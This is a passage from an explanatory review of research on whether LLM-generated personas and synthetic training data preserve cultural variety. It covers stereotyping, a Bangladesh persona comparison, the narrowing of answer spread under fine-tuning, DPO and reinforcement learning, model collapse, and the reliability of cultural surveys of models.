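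Changing the language doesn't necessarily add much variety either. In *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, GPT-4o took a personality test in six languages, both as itself and as simulated samples of people. The results varied slightly with the language but in no clear pattern. In every language, the model tended to answer like an agreeable, emotionally stable and moderately sociable person who respects social norms.

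### Which people the generator invents

All these tests start from a persona's identity and look at its answers. Stereotypes can also appear when a developer specifies a job or a temperament and the generator supplies the identity. *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (2025) examined 1.5 million personas that four models from the United States, China and France generated for 41 American occupations. Compared with official labour statistics, the models consistently included too many people from some groups and too few from others.

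*The Personality Trap* (2026) found a more troubling link when it asked models to create personas matching given personality scores. When psychoticism, a trait associated with hostility and disregard for others, was set to its maximum, several models overrepresented non-binary and LGBTQ+ people. Neither study is about national cultures, but a generator could link a trait to a nationality in the same way. For example, if it made most of its strict fathers Korean, an audit that started with Korean personas and checked their answers might miss the link.

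A persona's way of speaking can hide stereotypes. In *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025) measured how abstract and how specific generated text was, because sweeping statements about a group are a common form of stereotype. Asking models to write as members of a group did little to change either measure. They warn that a persona can spread stereotypes while appearing to give a marginalised group a voice. This is a particular risk for synthetic training data, since a stereotype written in the first person looks like a group member's own account.

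### Comparing personas with people in Bangladesh

*Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025) is one of the few studies that directly compare generated personas with the people they are meant to represent. A sociologist wrote 100 questions about politics, religion and gender in Bangladesh, on subjects such as the 1971 Liberation War, land disputes and the uprising of July 2024. Seven models answered as eight kinds of Bangladeshi, including men, women, Muslims and supporters of the two main parties. People who identified with each description answered the same questions.

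Three Bangladeshi annotators judged whether each answer fully explained the matter. About 87% of the human answers did. GPT-5 scored highest among the models, at 61.7%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 56.9% and Grok 3 at 55.5%. Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 scored between 45% and 53%, and AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large scored 37.3%.

The models were much worse at playing some groups than others. Jamba fully answered only 25% of the questions when playing a supporter of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party and 26.7% when playing a Buddhist, whereas no human group scored below 75%. The models were also consistently worse at playing women. A dataset built from such personas would be least informative about some of the groups on which developers most need data.

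The human answers also seemed more believable, averaging 6.21 on a seven-point credibility scale, compared with 5.48 for GPT-5 and 4.90 for Grok 3. They scored higher on empathy too, with 5.46 compared with 4.51 for Grok 3.

The models' cheerful tone may be part of the reason. Prama and colleagues scored the happiness of the words in each answer, and the models averaged 5.99 while people averaged 5.60. The models used words such as "harmony", "freedom" and "support" more often, and "violence", "corruption" and "failure" less often. Li and colleagues found a similar tone in model-written life stories of Americans. In answers about coups and communal violence, this tone also changes the content, because much of the question is about the conflict.

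The study is small and measures only some of what matters. A full explanation of the Liberation War shows knowledge, but a typical party supporter might give a partial or one-sided account. The total of 2,080 answers works out to one human answer per question and persona, so the comparison can't show whether the models captured disagreement among Bangladeshi women or among Muslims. The prompts gave only the persona's label and an instruction to match that person's knowledge and abilities. A persona with a home district, a family and a work history might have done better.

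GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so a newer model might also do better, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that newer models weren't reliably better at distinguishing between countries.

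## Does cultural variety survive training?

Varied training data helps only if the student model keeps the variety, and the evidence so far is discouraging. Models fine-tuned on real people's survey answers predict individual answers better but use a narrower range of answers. In the largest test, the range narrowed most outside the West. No study seems to have tested directly whether persona-conditioned or culturally seeded data makes a student model's output more varied than ordinary synthetic data does. Most of the tests that could settle the question have serious weaknesses.

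### Accuracy rises while the spread shrinks

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) had models predict people's WVS answers from short personas. The test used 10,000 respondent-question pairs, covering twelve countries and six questions. For each pair, a model received a persona of about 60 words based on the respondent and predicted that person's answer. One persona is a 68-year-old Australian man who is strongly traditional, generally trusting and deeply attached to his Roman Catholic faith. Ziaei tested eleven models as released, plus five versions fine-tuned on WVS answers to 15 other questions.

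Accuracy is the share of answers that a model predicts exactly. To measure spread, Ziaei uses a ratio of standard deviations:

σᵣ = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of the real answers

The ratio is calculated for each question in each country and then averaged. A value of 1 means the simulated people differ from one another as much as the real ones do. A value of 0.5 means half the spread, or a quarter of the variance. The ratio measures only variety within countries, and a model that answers at random could get a high value.

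The most informative comparison is between versions of one model at different points in its training. Ai2 built Tülu 3 from Llama 3.1 70B in three stages and released a version after each. Ziaei then fine-tuned the second version on the survey.

| Version | Accuracy | Spread ratio | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B base (pretraining only) | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
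| Tülu 3 after instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Tülu 3 after preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-trained version, fine-tuned on the WVS | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and replies, halved the spread and raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also opened the gap between Western countries and the rest. The Persona Hub personas behind some of Tülu 3's instructions didn't prevent the loss, but they may have reduced it, since there is no version trained without them for comparison.

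The last model in the table was the most accurate of the sixteen. Its ratio was between 0.70 and 0.87 for each of the Western countries, but 0.16 for Ethiopia and 0.11 for Nigeria. Asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, it answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents. The real Kenyan average was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The model's answer misreports what many Kenyans told the interviewers, though developers may well want an assistant to give that answer when it is not answering for someone else.

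A ratio of 1 is hard to reach here, because the models gave only their likeliest answer for each persona, and people who fit the same persona often disagree. Ziaei estimates that a model giving the average answer for each persona would have a ratio of about 0.31. By that standard, an overall ratio of 0.50 is unremarkable. The ratios for Nigeria and Ethiopia are more worrying because they fall below the 0.31 and 0.38 that the personas alone should have produced, which means the model's answers did not reflect differences that were in its prompt.

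The base model's ratio of 1.22 isn't ideal either, because its answers varied more than people's do. Even so, its answer distributions differed from the real ones by an average of 0.52 steps on the answer scale, about the same as the best fine-tuned model's 0.55.

### Why rewarding the likeliest answer shrinks the spread

Suppose 70% of the people who fit a persona say yes and 30% say no. A model that always says yes is right 70% of the time, while a model that says yes at random 70% of the time matches the group's spread of answers but is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The model with no spread therefore scores higher on accuracy. In Ziaei's data, always giving a country's most common answer would score 63.2%, higher than any of the models scored.

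The training method can have the same bias. Ziaei's most accurate model learned by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model two answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The preferred answer was the respondent's own, and the rejected one came from somebody who had answered differently. In the example, yes is the preferred answer in 70% of the pairs, so the odds in its favour are 7 to 3. In theory, DPO then multiplies the model's original odds of saying yes by

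(7/3)^(1/β),

where β is a setting that limits how far training can move the model. Ziaei set β to 0.05, which makes the exponent 20 and the multiplier about 23 million. Real training stops long before that point, but it pushes a 70% majority towards certainty.

Reinforcement learning did no better. Ziaei had a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, answer each question several times and reinforced the answers that received the most reward. Rewarding accuracy changed almost nothing. A second reward was meant to reflect the real distribution, so it was higher for answers that were more common among people in that country. With this reward, the ratio fell from 0.73 before training to 0.21.

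The second reward failed because, as Ziaei acknowledges, giving the most common answer maximises it. In the example, yes earns 1 point and no earns 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, so always saying yes earns an average of 1, while matching the real shares earns 0.83. A reward that scored a whole batch of answers against the real shares might work, so the experiment doesn't rule out reinforcement learning in general.

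Ziaei also blames cross-entropy, the standard training objective, saying that its best solution is the average answer for each persona. That is true of squared error, but under cross-entropy the ideal student gives every answer its real share, as explained earlier for CultureLLM. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to remove the spread, and with Qwen it lowered the ratio only from 0.73 to 0.68.

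In practice, though, supervised fine-tuning can remove much of the cultural variety. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six small models on answers from 20 WVS respondents in each of 14 countries, choosing respondents whose answers varied. Their diversity score compares the answers of personas from different countries, from 0 if they are always identical to 100 if they are as different as possible. Real people scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards, while their answers moved closer to those of the people they were imitating.

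The low scores mean that the models gave much the same answer whatever the country. Caricature would have raised the scores, because countries with opposite stock answers are as far apart as possible. On a question about how often people attend religious services, the trained models relied heavily on the most common answer, which 39% of people had chosen. Leaving American and Australian respondents out of the training data didn't help, so Western answers in the data were not the cause. Zhang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning confines many cultures to a small part of the network. Their evidence, which units in the network become active, is suggestive but doesn't prove the cause.

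### Getting the spread back

If a model still gave the right probability to less common answers, a developer could recover them by sampling at a higher temperature. Ziaei tried this with both models trained by DPO. For the Tülu model, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of the answers and raised the ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. For the Qwen model, the ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.65, but the match with the real distributions didn't improve. These results are stronger evidence of a loss than the ratios at temperature 0, because a model with the right probabilities would reproduce the full spread at temperature 1. Ziaei didn't repeat the test on the model trained by supervised fine-tuning, which might have recovered more of the spread.

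Mixing two models helped somewhat. Ziaei sent 5% of the questions to Qwen 3.5 9B, which had no survey training, and the rest to the fine-tuned Tülu model. On the held-out pairs, the ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and accuracy fell from 58.3% to 57.0%. Nigeria's ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.36, which is still low. Ziaei calls Qwen unaligned, but its developer had already instruction-tuned it. Qwen alone answered only 39% of questions correctly, so some of the extra spread is probably error.

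In a third approach, GPT-4o estimated what percentage of people matching a persona would choose each answer, and a program sampled one answer from those percentages. The ratio rose from 0.61 to 1.34, so the answers varied too much, and accuracy fell by 12 points. On the question about wife-beating, however, the ratio rose from 0 to 1.02. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite earlier work by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto in which models could often describe a group's range of opinion but not reproduce it one answer at a time. Makers of synthetic data could therefore ask the generator for the range first, then assign each simulated person a view.

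### The comparison nobody seems to have made

Ziaei trained on answers from real people, as did Zhang and colleagues. Their studies therefore test the training step and can't show whether synthetic data leads to more or less loss of variety. If a student model loses variety that was certainly in its data, a developer can't assume that a varied synthetic dataset will produce a varied student.

A direct test would use one generator to write two datasets of the same size on the same tasks, one with personas or cultural seeds and one without. Researchers would train a copy of the same model on each dataset, then compare how much each copy's answers and stories varied between and within countries. Searches turned up no published experiment of this kind. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych came close when they compared models trained on cultural conversations with models trained on conversations about maths,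 but they measured how well each model matched a country's survey answers rather than variety.

The closest test of variety in a student model's own writing varied the number of models that generated its training data. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, started from the human-written Dolly dataset. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the human answers, on answers from a single Llama model, or on answers from four different models. They then measured the perplexity of each student's writing under the original Llama, which is higher when that model finds the text less predictable.

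| Training data for Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity of its answers |
|---|---|
| None | 1.30 |
| Answers from one model | 1.26 |
| Answers from four models | 1.38 |
| Human answers | 2.68 |

Training on one model's answers made the student's writing slightly more predictable, and using four models reversed this. But the four models closed less than a tenth of the gap between the single model and human writers. Part of that gain may reflect a change of style, since text in another model's style is less predictable to Llama whether or not it contains more ideas. Jiang and colleagues warn that training on several models may add less variety than developers expect, because the models give such similar answers.

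### When students become generators

Many future models will train on text written by today's models, so a small loss could grow over several rounds of training. This can lead to a decline in quality or variety, usually called *model collapse*. Rare material is the most vulnerable. If a custom appears in one text in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 generated texts has a 37% chance of leaving it out. With 10,000 texts the chance is tiny, but a small dataset for a small community could easily lose the custom. *Position* (2026), a paper on the risks to low-resource communities, argues that repeated training pushes rare linguistic and cultural forms further to the margins. It also notes that the most dramatic collapses often come from unrealistic experiments in which each round's synthetic data replaces all the earlier data.

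Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether repeatedly training a model on its own output strengthens stereotypes about gender and work. They trained a very small model (half a billion parameters) on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They then had it write new biographies and trained it on them, repeating this five times. In one version, every new biography began with the first 30 tokens of a human one. A score for how unevenly the model recognised men's and women's professions rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round and 19.4 after five (higher is worse). The model's general knowledge had barely changed after the first round, so checking only that would have missed the problem.

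The later rounds are harder to interpret. When the model wrote whole biographies from three examples, the score peaked at 18.8 in the second round and then fell to 13.5. By then the model was doing no better than chance on a general knowledge test, so the lower score may just mean it had stopped working properly. The study covers gender in English biographies, but it is relevant to cultural seeding because stereotypes grew even when a human opening made up more than a third of the average biography.

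Larger models may be more stable. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and repeatedly trained them on their own output. When each round restarted from the original model, the trait usually stayed the same or faded. It grew in only 12 of 270 runs that used free-form documents. In one setup, a trait grew with 24 starting examples and almost vanished with 26. The main exception was that DPO reliably strengthened traits when it continued from the previous round's model and always preferred that model's latest answers.

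These results suggest that a generator's cultural defaults won't necessarily grow stronger with each round. They are less reassuring for developers who add cultural material, who would welcome the fading of a trait like contempt for humanity but would want a local way of telling stories to last. Roe and colleagues found that traits lasted better when each round used more data, in some cases for 20 rounds. That fits Fortier and colleagues' finding that a model needed several copies of an unfamiliar metaphor before picking it up.

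Filtering can make the loss worse. Developers often keep only generated texts that resemble a trusted set of real ones. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that this speeds up the loss of rare cases if the trusted set is incomplete. Its examples are hospitals and banks that can't pool their records, but the same logic applies to culture. A filter based on descriptions of city weddings would tend to discard accurate stories about village weddings. Qiao and colleagues reduced this loss by combining information from several organisations without sharing the raw data.

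The most common advice is to keep enough human data in every round of training. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable, but also warns that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse. The advice is hard to follow for many of the communities that cultural seeding is meant to help, because developers lack human text from them.

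### Can ten questions locate a model's culture?

Researchers usually judge a student's culture by giving it a questionnaire. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked whether the answers are stable enough to mean anything. They put ten standard survey questions, on subjects such as trust, national pride and abortion, to twelve models. Each model answered with 30 versions of the instructions, in neutral, friendly and combative tones. They also repeated one version ten times to measure random variation. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

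NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the spread of one model's answers when the prompt stays the same, σ_prompt is their spread when the instructions change, and σ_culture is the spread between the average answers of different models. A ratio above 1 means one model's answers vary more than the average answers of different models do. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%).

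The formula exaggerates the problem somewhat. If the two kinds of noise are independent, their combined spread is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is smaller than their sum. With both at 0.6 and a signal of 1, the ratio would be 0.85 instead of 1.2. The signal also measures differences between models, not between human cultures. Twelve models that shared the same Western views would have a weak signal, but we could still be confident that they were Western. All ten models that answered enough questions fell on the self-expression side of the Inglehart–Welzel map, as earlier studies had found.

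The effect of tone doesn't depend on this formula. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of the 29 alternative versions of the instructions. A researcher who used only one version could attribute a shift to training when a change in wording would have produced a similar shift.

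Refusals are another problem. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, which are among those that best separate cultures, and AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic, refused the one on national pride. Every question was in English, so the study can't show how AceGPT would have answered in Arabic. Nguyen and Ahmad also point out that consistent answers are only a minimum requirement. A model's answers could be the same every time and still not predict how it tells a story or advises a grieving family.

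### When the test resembles the training data

A student model trained on survey answers has an advantage on any similar survey, as with CulturePark's good results on Hofstede's questionnaire. The model may still have learned nothing about how people in a country live.

The overlap can be hard to see. Ziaei's personas, for example, include a label for where someone stands between survival and self-expression values. That label comes from a WVS score that already includes the answers to two of the six test questions. On the question of whether men make better political leaders, knowing the label raised the accuracy of a simple prediction by seven points. To check whether this had distorted the main result, Ziaei removed both questions. The fine-tuned model's spread ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.43, so the overlap did not cause the loss.

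Pretraining may also have exposed models to the test. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, which evaluates its method only on the WVS, notes that models may handle the Inglehart–Welzel framework more easily than less studied subjects because so much has been written about it.

Persona collections can create the same problem. Greco and colleagues at NVIDIA recommend Nemotron-Personas for both generating training data and evaluating models. If a developer uses the Vietnamese set for both, the training data and the test will lack people from the northern highlands, and the student's score won't reveal the gap. A better formula doesn't necessarily help. C-DIST would give ten identical adapters a perfect score, and the measure in *Cultural Divergence Preservation* can't detect when two countries' answers have been swapped.

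Using a model as the judge is circular in another way. Models tend to rate their own writing more highly, and Schaffelder and Gatt cite evidence that they also give higher ratings to text that is more predictable to them. In their data, Llama 3.1 8B's median perplexity was 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on answers from other small models and 7.04 on human answers. A judge with this bias would probably rate a familiar, generic account of an Indonesian wedding above an unusual but accurate one, and so reward the defaults that cultural seeding is supposed to change.

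Schaffelder and Gatt found that fine-tuning reduced this self-preference, most with human data and least with answers from a single model. Choosing a judge from another company may also help, but only to the extent that its defaults differ from the generator's. If the judge lacks knowledge of a place, neither step supplies it. In the Updesh project, GPT-4o's fluency judgments matched those of native speakers only around half the time, and fluency is much easier to judge than whether a family would behave as described.
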